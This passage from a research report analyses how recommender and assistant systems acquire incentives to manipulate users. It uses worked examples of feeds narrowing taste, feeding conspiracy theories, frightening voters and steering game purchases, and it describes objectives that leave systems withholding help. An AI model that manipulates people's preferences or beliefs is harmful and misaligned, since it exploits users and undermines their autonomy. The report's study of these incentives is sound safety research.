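Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having an incentive and acting on it. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. When a recommender learns only from immediate clicks, the incentive to drive people away is usually present but hidden, because nothing in training connects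 a recommendation with who uses the system later. The danger is that an engineer might reveal the incentive by changing the training procedure, even if the measure of performance stays the same.

The change they tested was *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a system in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each copy may learn from immediate reward alone, but the selection favours copies that have done well for any reason.

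One test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round, just as showing the original hook gives up clicks now for more clicks later. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should always defect. Their agents did so without population-based training, but often learned to cooperate when it was used with large populations. In a second test, a system predicted two random numbers and could make one easier to predict next time by predicting the other badly. Population-based training also led it to do this.

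Selection over a longer period explains part of this, since copies that cooperated earlier have more reward later. But agents also learned to cooperate when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when reward is measured. Selection favors cooperation because of this correlation, even though cooperating now still loses half a point.

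They then built a simulated news recommender in which a user's interest in a topic grows whenever the recommender puts that topic at the top. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

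Better recommendations change people faster in this simulation regardless of the training method, so recommenders need to be compared at equal accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change than those without it. Below that level they caused less, which suggests that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the opportunity to influence users. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the influence on users into the simulation. The experiment tests how a training procedure uses that influence and does not measure how strong it is in real readers.

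### Swapping users, and scoring them as they were

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner acts to increase later rewards in one copy, the next learner placed there receives the benefit.

If many feeds run the original two-step example and exchange users at random after the first item, every feed serves the same mixture of narrow and varied users at the second step. All feeds therefore have the same expected number of clicks at that step. At the first step, a feed that shows the hook gets 0.4 clicks and one that shows the balanced item gets 0.6, so the balanced feeds stay ahead by 0.2 and selection favours them. Unlike a path-specific objective, exchanging users requires no estimate of anyone's taste.

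Context swapping reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to nearly the level seen without population-based training, but agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

Farquhar and colleagues reused that simulation to compare context swapping with path-specific objectives, in the same experiment that tested the policy, drift and fixed baselines. They used twenty environments, ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with selection every ten steps, and repeated it with 100 random seeds. Each recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks in the usual way. They applied the path-specific objective only at selection, where the score used the preferences from one of the three baselines instead of the users' real ones. The objective therefore acted on the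 pressure Krueger and colleagues had identified.

All three baselines slowed the change in preferences, but none stopped it. Preferences drifted even when recommendations were random, because people in this simulation always grow more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift even without an incentive to, since it keeps showing people topics they already like. Removing the incentive eliminated only the extra drift that selection had caused.

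Context swapping kept drift low at first because changing environments at every step slowed learning, but it ended with more drift than ordinary training. Swapping later made the recommenders more accurate, and more accurate recommenders changed users faster. Farquhar and colleagues identify two further weaknesses. Learners eventually return to environments they have already influenced, so the incentive weakens but does not disappear. The environments also diverge after the start, whereas a policy baseline restarts from the user's actual situation at each decision.

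None of the methods appreciably changed how quickly users' loyalty shifted. Farquhar and colleagues wanted this result because they had classed loyalty as robust. But a recommender may still gain by attracting predictable people and losing the rest, which is the other kind of influence Krueger and colleagues describe. This could leave it with a narrow audience even if no user's taste had narrowed.

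### When something else stands in for taste

In the unstable feed, the system scores its options correctly, and the best option happens to change the user. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a different failure, in which a system learns to manipulate people because it gets the counterfactual wrong.

Their example is a mobile game that matches each new player with an opponent and earns money when the player buys weapons. One known trick is to match the player with someone more skilled who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, concludes that the weapon was responsible and buys it. To remove the incentive, the designer marks the player's ranking of the weapons as delicate and has the system predict purchases as though that ranking had not changed.

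This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns the same thing about fighting with swords whichever one the opponent carries. With the original ranking inserted, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in either case, so it has no incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy one.

Now replace the flashy sword with an equally expensive mace. Watching an opponent use a mace teaches the player how to handle one, so the player's knowledge of the game changes together with the ranking. The system's data contain two kinds of player:

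- those who faced a longsword, learned about swords, kept their original ranking and bought the longsword;
- those who faced a mace, learned about maces, came to overrate the mace and bought it.

To score the second match, the system has to predict what a player who had learned about maces but kept the original ranking would buy. Its data include no such player, and two different models fit the data perfectly. If the system uses the model that attributes purchases to the ranking, the remedy works. If it uses the model that attributes them to knowledge, inserting the original ranking does not change the prediction, and the system matches players with mace-wielders just as it would have under the unaltered objective.

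Armstrong and Gorman trace the problem to *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a robust variable carries information about the delicate one, a learning system can use the robust variable as a proxy. The proxy is accurate in every situation the system encounters and fails only in the counterfactual that the objective depends on.

The two-step feed with its original click probabilities can fail in the same way. Suppose the designer treats a user's watch history as robust and trains a model on past logs to predict the second click from history and taste. In the logs, every user who has seen the hook has narrow taste and everyone else has varied taste, so the model can attribute the rise from 0.6 to 0.9 to taste, to history or partly to each. If it attributes a share h to history, it predicts that a user who has seen the hook but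 still has varied taste will click with probability 0.6 + 0.3h. The hook then scores 1.0 + 0.3h, which beats the balanced item's 1.2 if h is above two thirds.

More data of the same kind would not fix this. Data on exceptional users would help in principle, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that such people may be unusual in other ways. Their example is an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. A system that learned the missing case from this player would plan for all other players as if they were artists too.

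In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers who had defined the incentive agreed that a variable can still be affected by side effects when the incentive is absent. The researchers had renamed it an *instrumental* control incentive to make this clear. Armstrong replied that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The behaviour would indeed look the same from outside, but its cause is a wrong estimate, which an experiment could sometimes correct. For example, if the game taught some players to use a mace without changing their ranking, the two models would predict different purchases by those players.

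Another commenter suggested also treating knowledge of the game as delicate. This blocks one route of influence, but any other variable that changes along with the ranking can provide another. Each variable added to the delicate set also leaves the system less able to increase purchases by legitimate means, and the commenter observed that with enough additions, one might as well choose opponents with a random number generator.

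### Selection after training

Companies usually train several systems, compare them and deploy the best one. This selection can restore the pressure to influence users that the objective removed.

Suppose a company trains twenty feeds with the path-specific objective, using the original click probabilities, and two of them mistakenly learn to show the hook first. The company then ranks the feeds by total clicks, and the hook gets 1.3 while the balanced item gets 1.2. In each round, it replaces the four worst feeds with copies of the four best. The number of feeds that show the hook first rises from two to four, then to eight, twelve, sixteen and twenty. After five rounds, every feed narrows its users' taste, although the training objective gave no credit for doing so. Noisy measurements would slow this trend but not change its direction.

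If the company instead compares the feeds by path-specific score, the hook gets 1.0 and the balanced item 1.2, and both faulty feeds are eliminated in the first round. Farquhar and colleagues' simulation used this kind of selection. It is much harder on a live platform, because an ordinary test records clicks from users as they are, including any whose taste the feed has already changed. A team that manually picks whichever version gets the most engagement therefore applies the same selection pressure toward influencing users.

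The strength of the pressure depends on how much reward the objective gives up. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post imagines a system that suggests five posts in a row. People follow a cat link half the time. They follow a first panda link only 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who does becomes fascinated by pandas and follows all the later ones. If people who don't follow a link leave the site, five cat posts bring an expected 0.97 clicks and five panda posts bring 2.0. With opinions held at their starting point, the panda posts score only 0.66, so a path-specific system shows cats. The objective works as intended here, but any later comparison by clicks will strongly favour a system that failed to learn it.

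### Models that are not optimal

The proof that a path-specific objective removes the incentive to influence users applies to an agent that is optimal for that objective. A trained model is only approximately optimal, and it can learn behaviour that its objective does not favour.

Krueger and colleagues observed this in a learner without population-based training. They ran Q-learning on the prisoner's dilemma, again with a discount factor of 0, so the optimal agent always defects. Yet in three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it mostly repeated its own moves, it usually cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defected after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. Its value estimates for the two moves stayed close together, and it never learned that defecting was better.

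A recommender could make the same mistake. If a feed has mostly shown a user hooks, the user's taste has already narrowed by the time the feed estimates the value of another hook, so the estimate includes the benefit of the feed's past influence. A path-specific objective would prevent this only if training replaced the user's real taste with the default taste wherever the real taste had affected the data.

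The objective also gives a model little incentive to unlearn influence that barely lowers its score. If a user with varied taste clicked the original hook with probability 0.59 instead of 0.4, the path-specific scores would be 1.19 for the hook and 1.2 for the balanced item. A feed that had learned to show the hook, perhaps from earlier training on ordinary clicks, would lose only a hundredth of a click by continuing to show it. The objective contains no penalty for the change in taste, so training would have only that small difference to correct the behavior.

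Whether an incentive exists can depend on how we draw the diagram. Carey gives an example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, of a Q-learning system in an environment with two time steps. If we model the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, it has an instrumental control incentive over the next state. We could also model only the part that picks the action with the highest estimated value. That part maximises a number computed from the present state and the action, so its influence on the next state counts as a side effect and the diagram no longer shows an incentive. The physical system is the same in both cases, and any harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

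Carey considers incentive models a success at organising the field, since they show that worries about user preferences, reward tampering and self-fulfilling predictions have a common structure. He calls them a partial success as a guide to building safe systems, because few researchers have applied them in practice. One reason is that to use a path-specific objective, a designer must know either how the agent represents its influence on people or how people's preferences would develop without that influence. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and any causal knowledge they have acquired is spread across their weights, where designers can't easily read or change it.

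He adds that safety often depends on the exact size of an effect, which a graph cannot show. He recommends that researchers start from a specific safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, rather than develop the concepts first and then look for applications. He considers it an open question whether users' opinions, or any of the other delicate variables he discusses, are stable against unintentional influence.

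### Whether people pull back

People may be more stable than a simulation in which every article leaves a permanent mark. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model users who notice that their opinions are drifting and respond by clicking less. An opinion x lies between −1 and 1, x₀ is the user's innate opinion, and u is the position of the recommended content. With the weights from their experiments, the next opinion is

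0.25x₀ + 0.2x + 0.55u if the user clicks, and

0.56x₀ + 0.44x if the user does not.

In the main case, the platform always recommends the same content, so it isn't steering anyone. Suppose a user starts at their innate opinion of −1, firmly against some proposal, and sees only articles at 1, firmly in favour. If they click every time, their opinion settles at 0.375, moderately in favour, even though nobody aimed to change it. If they then stop clicking, the distance from their innate opinion shrinks by more than half at each step and is below 0.1 after four steps.

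A user who gradually gives up clicking returns to their innate opinion. In the simulations, users did better if they instead cut back only when they had drifted too far. These users ended up clicking on two items in every eight. They finished each block of eight steps within 0.1 of their innate opinion, although they drifted further in the middle of the block. The platform earned most from users who never resisted.

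This recovery follows from Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's assumption that the innate opinion has at least as much weight as the current one. They justify it on the grounds that other forces in a person's life pull them back towards a baseline. If the innate opinion had no weight, someone who stopped clicking would keep whatever opinion the feed had left them with. The model shows what people could do if they were stable in this way, but testing whether they are would take experiments with real users.

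Even users who withdraw may still be influenced by the platform through other people. A later paper by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), places one such user among people who click everything, and lets everyone's opinions depend partly on their neighbours'. If constant clicking would carry the user past their limit, the probability that they click falls to zero in the long run, but their neighbours still pass on the platform's influence. With the weights above, suppose that everyone starts at −1 and sees content at 1, and that the cautious user is influenced only by the others. The neighbours settle at 0.375, and the cautious user settles at about −0.39 without clicking on anything. The paper also finds that people prefer to cut back only if they care enough about keeping their opinion, relative to how much they enjoy the platform.

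The path-specific feed can do more harm than an ordinary feed when users react to changes in their taste. In the unstable example, a user with varied taste clicks the hook with probability 0.7. If half of all users notice that their taste has narrowed and leave before the second item, showing the hook first earns an ordinary feed 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.15 clicks. Showing the balanced item first earns 1.3, so the ordinary feed does that and leaves the user's taste alone at that step. The path-specific feed calculates as if the user's taste were still varied, so it predicts that no one will leave. It scores the hook at 1.4, shows it and loses half its users. Classing visits as robust does not correct this, because the calculation predicts each visit from the inserted taste.

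## Help that works by changing the user

A good teacher changes what a student knows and often what the student likes. Therapists, running coaches and friends with better record collections also do much of their good by changing people. A system that earns nothing by changing its users seems to have little reason to help them in these ways. The argument has three premises:

1. A path-specific objective gives no credit for reward that an action produces by changing the delicate state.
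2. Teaching, therapy, breaking a habit and introducing someone to a new art do most of their good by changing a person's knowledge, feelings or tastes.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

If the designer has marked the user's knowledge, feelings and tastes as delicate, the agent has no reason to offer help that works by changing them when another action directly earns more reward.

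### The hook as an introduction to music

The same two-step feed can describe a music recommender. The hook becomes an introduction to an unfamiliar kind of music, such as Indian raga, and the balanced item becomes a mix of songs the listener already enjoys. The narrow taste becomes an acquired love of raga. A new listener still clicks the introduction with probability 0.4 and the familiar mix with probability 0.6, and someone who has acquired the taste still clicks raga with probability 0.9.

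An ordinary feed plays the raga first because that yields 1.3 expected clicks, against 1.2 for the familiar mix. The path-specific feed scores the raga at 1.0 and the familiar mix at 1.2, so the listener gets the familiar mix. The same numbers kept the hook away from the viewer in the original example, so anyone who welcomed that result has to accept this one. The objective scores developing a listener's taste the same way as getting a viewer hooked because its inputs are the click probabilities and the designer's choice of what is delicate, and neither indicates whether a change is good for the person.

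The loss is smaller than it may seem. If the new listener clicked the introduction with probability 0.65, the introduction would score 0.65 + 0.6 = 1.25, and the path-specific feed would play it. The feed withholds help that is unpleasant at first, as running can be for the first fortnight or a Russian grammar in its opening chapters.

### Unrewarded, but not forbidden

One reply is that Farquhar and colleagues' method doesn't prohibit any of this help, whereas a rule against influence would have banned the raga even at 0.65. But whether the help reaches the user depends on its immediate appeal, which has little to do with how much good it does.

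Consider a tutoring program that earns a point for each question a student answers correctly. There are two questions. Before the first, the program can give a hint or explain the method. The default is to give a hint, which teaches nothing:

| First move | First question right | Second question right | Real total | Score if knowledge is delicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 |
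| Explanation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |

An ordinary program explains the method, and a path-specific program gives the hint. The path-specific program is allowed to explain the method but never will, so the effect on the student is much the same as if explaining were banned.

A better baseline doesn't help. Suppose the designer replaces the default with the behaviour of an excellent human tutor, who would have explained the method. The calculation now uses a student who understands the method whatever the program does, so the hint scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the explanation 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The program still gives the hint, which scores 0.3 higher, the same margin as before.

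### Letting the system use what people know

The designer could instead classify knowledge as robust and only taste as delicate. The explanation then scores 1.5 and the hint 1.3, so the program teaches. This is probably the right fix for arithmetic, but it has two weaknesses.

A student who comes to understand fractions may start to enjoy them and stop giving up on hard questions. The objective also cuts the arrows from the robust state to the delicate one, so the score excludes any benefit that knowledge produces through enjoyment. If a student who understood the method but still hated mathematics would get the second question right with probability 0.65, the explanation scores 0.6 + 0.65 = 1.25. This is less than the 1.3 that hints score, so the program goes back to giving hints.

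The other weakness is that an agent may use anything robust to gain reward. Suppose a voter asks an assistant for the arguments about a ballot measure, and the assistant earns a point if the voter later reports having reached a decision. If the assistant takes the default action of giving only the polling hours, the voter reaches a decision with probability 0.3. A careful summary of the evidence raises this to 0.6, and an alarming, one-sided summary raises it to 0.8.

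If the designer treats the voter's beliefs as robust, the assistant scores higher by alarming the voter. If the designer treats them as delicate, both summaries score 0.3, the same as the polling hours. The assistant then has no incentive to frighten the voter, but it also has no reason to answer the question well.

### Paying for help that someone asked for

People often ask to be changed, and a designer could reward the system for doing what they ask. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit installs an app that earns a point for each day without a cigarette. Today the app can offer a distracting game or a coping exercise. With the game, the smoker has a 0.7 probability of not smoking today, but the craving stays as it was, so the probability for tomorrow is 0.5. The exercise is unpleasant and the probability for today is only 0.5, but it weakens the craving, which raises the probability for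 tomorrow to 0.8.

Over the two days, the exercise scores 1.3 and the game scores 1.2. If craving is treated as delicate and the game is the default, the exercise scores only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the app offers the game. Because the smoker asked for this kind of help, the designer can add a bonus for offering the exercise. The bonus doesn't depend on the craving, so the path-specific calculation counts it in full, and any bonus above 0.2 makes the app offer the exercise.

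But the bonus rewards delivering an exercise whether or not it reduces the craving, so the designer has to know in advance which exercises to reward, and the app has no incentive to find better ones. To reward results instead, the designer would have to class craving as robust. The app could then earn reward from anything that reduces smoking. If gruesome messages about lung disease gave probabilities of 0.6 today and 0.9 tomorrow, they would score 1.5 and beat the exercise, even if the smoker, who asked to quit, had not agreed to be terrified.

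Requests can also conflict. Carroll and colleagues open their paper on dynamic rewards with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. Obeying the first request overrides what she wants now, but obeying the second leaves her unable to commit herself in advance. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI system, unlike a person, can credibly commit to a plan, assuming the user cannot switch it off, though most people would want to keep that ability.

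### When the standard of judgement changes

Alice's case is hard because she judges the assistant by different standards at different times. The dynamic-reward decision process represents this with a set Θ of possible standards, each with its own reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities are joint over the next state of the world and the next standard. A standard covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, moods and beliefs.

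A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ is used to score every step, including steps where the person no longer holds that standard. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every standard the person could come to hold.

The conspiracy example from earlier in the report is normatively ambiguous. Showing Bob conspiracy theories makes him a believer or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. His ratings are:

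| | Original Bob | Believing Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

The best policy by Bob's original standard is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a believer, but the best policy by his standard as a believer is always to show them.

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once the nudge has energised her, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Many people side with the original Bob but at least lean towards the energised Diana. If both reactions are right, no rule based only on the numbers can give the correct answer in both cases. The hook and the raga form the same kind of pair.

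### Eight ways to choose a standard

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that could settle which standard to use. In the table, r(θ, t) is the rating that standard θ gives to what happens at step t, θ_t is the standard the person holds at that step, and H is the number of steps. The totals are for a Bob who starts with his original outlook and lives through three steps:

| Objective | What the system maximises | Always do nothing | Always show |
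|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t r(θ_t, t) | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Σ_t r(θ_H, t) | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Σ_t r(θ_0, t) | 30 | −300 |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) × r(θ, t) | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t r(θ_t, t), using only policies that leave the course of θ as inaction would | 30 | Ruled out |
| Myopic reward | r(θ_t, t) for the present step alone | 10 | −100 |
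| Privileged reward | Σ_t r(θ*, t) for a standard θ* chosen by the designer | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every standard must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Allowed | Ruled out |

*Real-time reward* scores each moment by the preferences the user has at that moment, as clicks do, and it makes Bob a believer. Someone could defend this result by saying that two happy steps outweigh one bad one, but adding the ratings only makes sense if 100 points mean the same to the original Bob and the believer. The original Bob could also say that he would have given a far lower rating had he known how many steps it had to outweigh, but the believer could then raise his own ratings in reply, and so on without end.

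Maximizing real-time reward can lead a system to influence a person even when they prefer inaction both before and after being influenced. In another example, a person at first rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so they still prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, inaction earns a real-time total of 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system influences them because they then rate both options higher.

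*Final reward* judges the whole course of events by the preferences of the person's last self. This is appealing because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But it ignores the earlier selves' preferences, and it favours converting Bob even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

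*Initial reward* evaluates every outcome by the preferences the user started with. This protects Bob in the original example, but if he already believes conspiracy theories when he starts using the system, it keeps him a believer. If he stopped believing by chance, the system would show him conspiracy theories until he believed again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Their more ordinary example is Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, though he might otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the chatbot periodically may not help, because a user whose outlook it has preserved will ask for more of the same.

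Lock-in can involve actively preventing a person's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person cooking together in a video game. At first the person likes only delivering finished soups, but each onion they put in a pot moves their preference halfway towards onion work. A robot that judges everything by the initial preference has reason to keep the person away from the onions, even when picking one up would raise the team's score.

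Optimizing initial reward can also push someone away from their original outlook. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates being a poet and rates each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

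*Natural-shifts reward* uses the standards the person would have held if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues put Farquhar and colleagues' work in this category. The person's standards can still mature, but the system gets no credit for helping them do better than they would have done alone, which is the complaint about the tutor. This reward doesn't protect the unhappy poet either, since he would have kept his ambition without the system.

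*Constrained real-time reward* maximises the ratings people give at each moment but allows only policies that don't affect how their standards develop. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, only doing nothing meets this constraint. *Myopic reward*, the one-step planning discussed earlier, still favours clickbait and shows Bob conspiracy theories if he already believes them.

*Privileged reward* has the designer pick one standard as the correct one, which might be what the person would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The definition leaves this difficult choice to the designer. Even a well-meant choice can go wrong, because serving the chosen standard may lead the person to abandon it, as happens with the poet's ambition.

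*ParetoUD* is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which means that the policy is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person could come to hold. Among such policies, the system picks one that it could not improve by one standard without making it worse by another. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's two possible future selves disagree about which is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. The weakness is that a policy can be ruled out by a single standard. If the smoker rates the coping exercise one point below inaction during a craving and 100 points above it when calm, the system cannot choose the exercise.

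### What path-specific objectives inherit

A path-specific objective avoids the active kind of lock-in. The robot in the kitchen blocks the onions because they would change the real player's preferences, and the player would then act on the new ones. A path-specific robot simulates the player with the inserted preferences, so in its calculation an onion doesn't change what the player wants, and the robot has no reason to block it. It also doesn't try to reconvert a lapsed believer, because it starts each calculation from the person's present outlook.

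A path-specific system can keep putting off help that would change the user. Suppose Bob is already a believer, and the default is to do nothing, under which he would recover after one step. The system scores the current step by the believer's standard and later steps by the original one. Showing him a conspiracy theory at this step and stopping at the next gives 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, while stopping immediately gives −100 + 10 + 10 = −80. The system therefore shows him one and plans to stop at the next step. But Bob is still a believer then, so the system repeats the calculation and puts off stopping again. Carroll and colleagues get the same result when they let a natural-shifts system replan at every step.

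The system has no incentive to keep Bob a believer, and its forecast assumes that he will recover. But he never does, because the best action each day is one that prevents his recovery.

### Whether every objective must fail

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful, and that a straightforward solution may not exist. They support the claim of undesirable influence well, with a worked example for each objective it applies to. They give less evidence of excessive caution. They grade the behaviour that each objective recommends in five small examples, and neither the constrained objective nor ParetoUD gets a failing grade. They even grade leaving Diana on the sofa as roughly acceptable. They argue that an objective that usually recommends inaction would make teaching programs and therapy chatbots pointless,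 because these exist to influence people.

The examples earlier in this section fill some of the gap. If knowledge counts as part of a person's standard, the constrained objective rules out explaining fractions, even though the student would rate the explanation higher than the hint both before and after. This looks like a plain failure. ParetoUD allows the explanation but rules out the coping exercise. Whether that is a failure is more debatable, because someone might hold that a person in distress is entitled to refuse the exercise.

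The failure of eight objectives also doesn't show that a ninth would fail. The comparison of Bob and Diana is more general because it covers every rule that uses only the ratings and transition probabilities, but it assumes that the two cases have the same ratings. Carroll and colleagues concede that the argument partly depends on leaving things out of the model. If Bob and Diana also rated the prospect of *becoming* someone with the other outlook, the numbers might differ, and a rule could then treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers will rarely manage to elicit everything that matters, so two morally different cases may well end up with similar numbers in practice.

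Carroll and colleagues say there is nothing wrong with privileged reward if the designer picks a standard that leads to good behaviour. Their objection is that picking one is hard, so their result doesn't show that no objective works. Someone has to make a moral judgement that doesn't follow from the mathematics, and dividing the state into delicate and robust parts is one way of making it. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about this, because people routinely help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

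### Preferences about preferences

The missing information might be what people want to want. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away. Carroll and colleagues call such wishes *meta-preferences*, following earlier work by George and by Franklin and others. Their model can represent these wishes only indirectly, and they suggest having the reward function evaluate a change from one standard to another.

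In a path-specific objective, this would be an extra reward for a change the person has asked for. Suppose the listener tells the feed, "I'd like to get into music I don't understand yet", and the designer adds a reward b if the listener acquires the taste. The raga then scores 1.0 + b, which beats the familiar mix once b is above 0.2. The click probabilities are the same in the video case, but the viewer hasn't asked to become obsessed with one kind of video, so the designer adds no reward and the hook still loses with a score of 1.0.

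The designer has to leave the arrow from taste to clicks out of the calculation, so the feed still can't benefit from clicks it gains by changing the user's taste. The new arrow from taste to the extra reward does count, which deliberately gives the feed an instrumental control incentive over the user's taste. The designer must also treat the wish as delicate and fix its value before the feed acts. Otherwise the feed could earn the reward by convincing users that they had always wanted to be obsessed.

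This change doesn't make the score harder to identify from experiments. Because the total is a sum, the designer can estimate clicks under the default taste and the extra reward under the real taste separately, then add them. This works even though taste now looks like a recanting witness, since it affects the total along one path that counts and another that doesn't.

Finding out what people wish to want is harder. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A wish about what to want belongs mostly to the third layer, and the layers can conflict. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that asking about preferences partly creates them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. Similarly,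 a sign-up page that asks "Would you like to discover new things?" will lead many users to say they wish to be changed. The feed must therefore have no control over when or how users are asked.

Even a sincere wish specifies only where the person wants to end up. With b in place, the feed earns the same reward whether it builds a love of raga through good introductions or by playing nothing else for a month.

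### Endorsement before and after

Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are "reflectively endorsed", one of several conditions they set along with limits on how far a system may shift preferences. Whether a person endorses a change can depend on when they judge it.

Carroll and colleagues describe a debate about this among philosophers who study *nudges*, attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment afterwards. Pettigrew objects that this test can mislead when the nudge has manipulated the people judging it, as it has with believing Bob. He proposes requiring that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this requirement from a single nudge to a whole policy.

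The judgement the user makes beforehand fits easily into a path-specific objective because the system's action can't affect it. The designer can use it as a reward or as a condition. But people often can't judge a new taste before they have it. Paul argues elsewhere that they therefore lack the usual rational basis for choices that will change who they are. The listener who has never heard a raga can say whether an introduction sounds worthwhile, but not what it is like to love the music.

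The person's later judgement does depend on the action. If the reward includes that judgement through the person's real preferences, the agent has an incentive to produce people who approve. If the calculation substitutes the default preferences, the judgement is no longer the changed person's own. A designer could keep the judgement out of training and use it only as a check, surveying former users and withdrawing any method they regret. That would lead the designer to withdraw the gruesome messages if ex-smokers resented them. But a designer who repeats the survey over many versions of a system and keeps the ones with the happiest former users is selecting for whatever makes people approve, which in some versions may be real help.

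### Persuasion that goes through reasons

Another approach is to look at how a change comes about. The Google DeepMind studies of manipulation described earlier distinguished persuasion that gives people evidence to weigh from manipulation that bypasses their reasoning. A path-specific objective suits this distinction fairly well, because the designer can cut one route to a belief while leaving another open.

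Return to the voter. Suppose the diagram has two routes from the assistant's summary to the decision, one through the voter's assessment of the evidence and one through fear. The designer marks fear as delicate and the assessment as robust. The alarming summary leads to a decision with probability 0.8, but suppose the evidence in it would have raised the probability only from 0.3 to 0.4 in a voter who stayed as calm as before. The careful summary works entirely through evidence:

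| What the designer marks as delicate | Careful summary | Alarming summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The voter's beliefs as a whole | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fear only | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Only the last row gives the assistant a reason to answer the question well. It also counters the argument about withheld help in this case, since the assistant gets credit when the voter's mind changes.

To use the method, a designer would have to measure fear and assessment separately and predict how a frightened voter would have decided while calm. Fear may also affect how people assess evidence. Evidence can be frightening for good reason, as in a flood warning, and cutting the arrow from the evidence to fear would remove credit for a warning that works through that fear.

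Influencing a voter only through reasons isn't safe by itself either, because the voter can weigh an invented statistic and still be misled by it. Kanwal and Tran include being "epistemically grounded" among their conditions, which suggests that beliefs should be based on evidence. Carroll and colleagues mention that an objective could account for this by evaluating every outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. An assistant scored this way would gain nothing from the false statistic, but somebody would have to know which beliefs about the ballot measure are correct, and voters disagree about that on many measures.

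### Preferences with a history

All these tests give some weight to what the person wanted before the system acted. Kanwal and Tran point to traditions that would give those wants no weight in certain cases. Public health programmes treat the wish to smoke as a product of addiction and misinformation, and so as a fair target for change. Bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. Feminist scholars argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and family, so a preference for less may reflect what someone has learned to expect.

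A path-specific objective doesn't account for this history, because its baseline starts from the person's state at the moment of choice. The designer would need an earlier baseline, such as what the smoker would have wanted if they had never been addicted. Platforms seldom have records from that far back. A system that used such a baseline would also be acting on hypothetical preferences, sometimes against the person's stated wishes.
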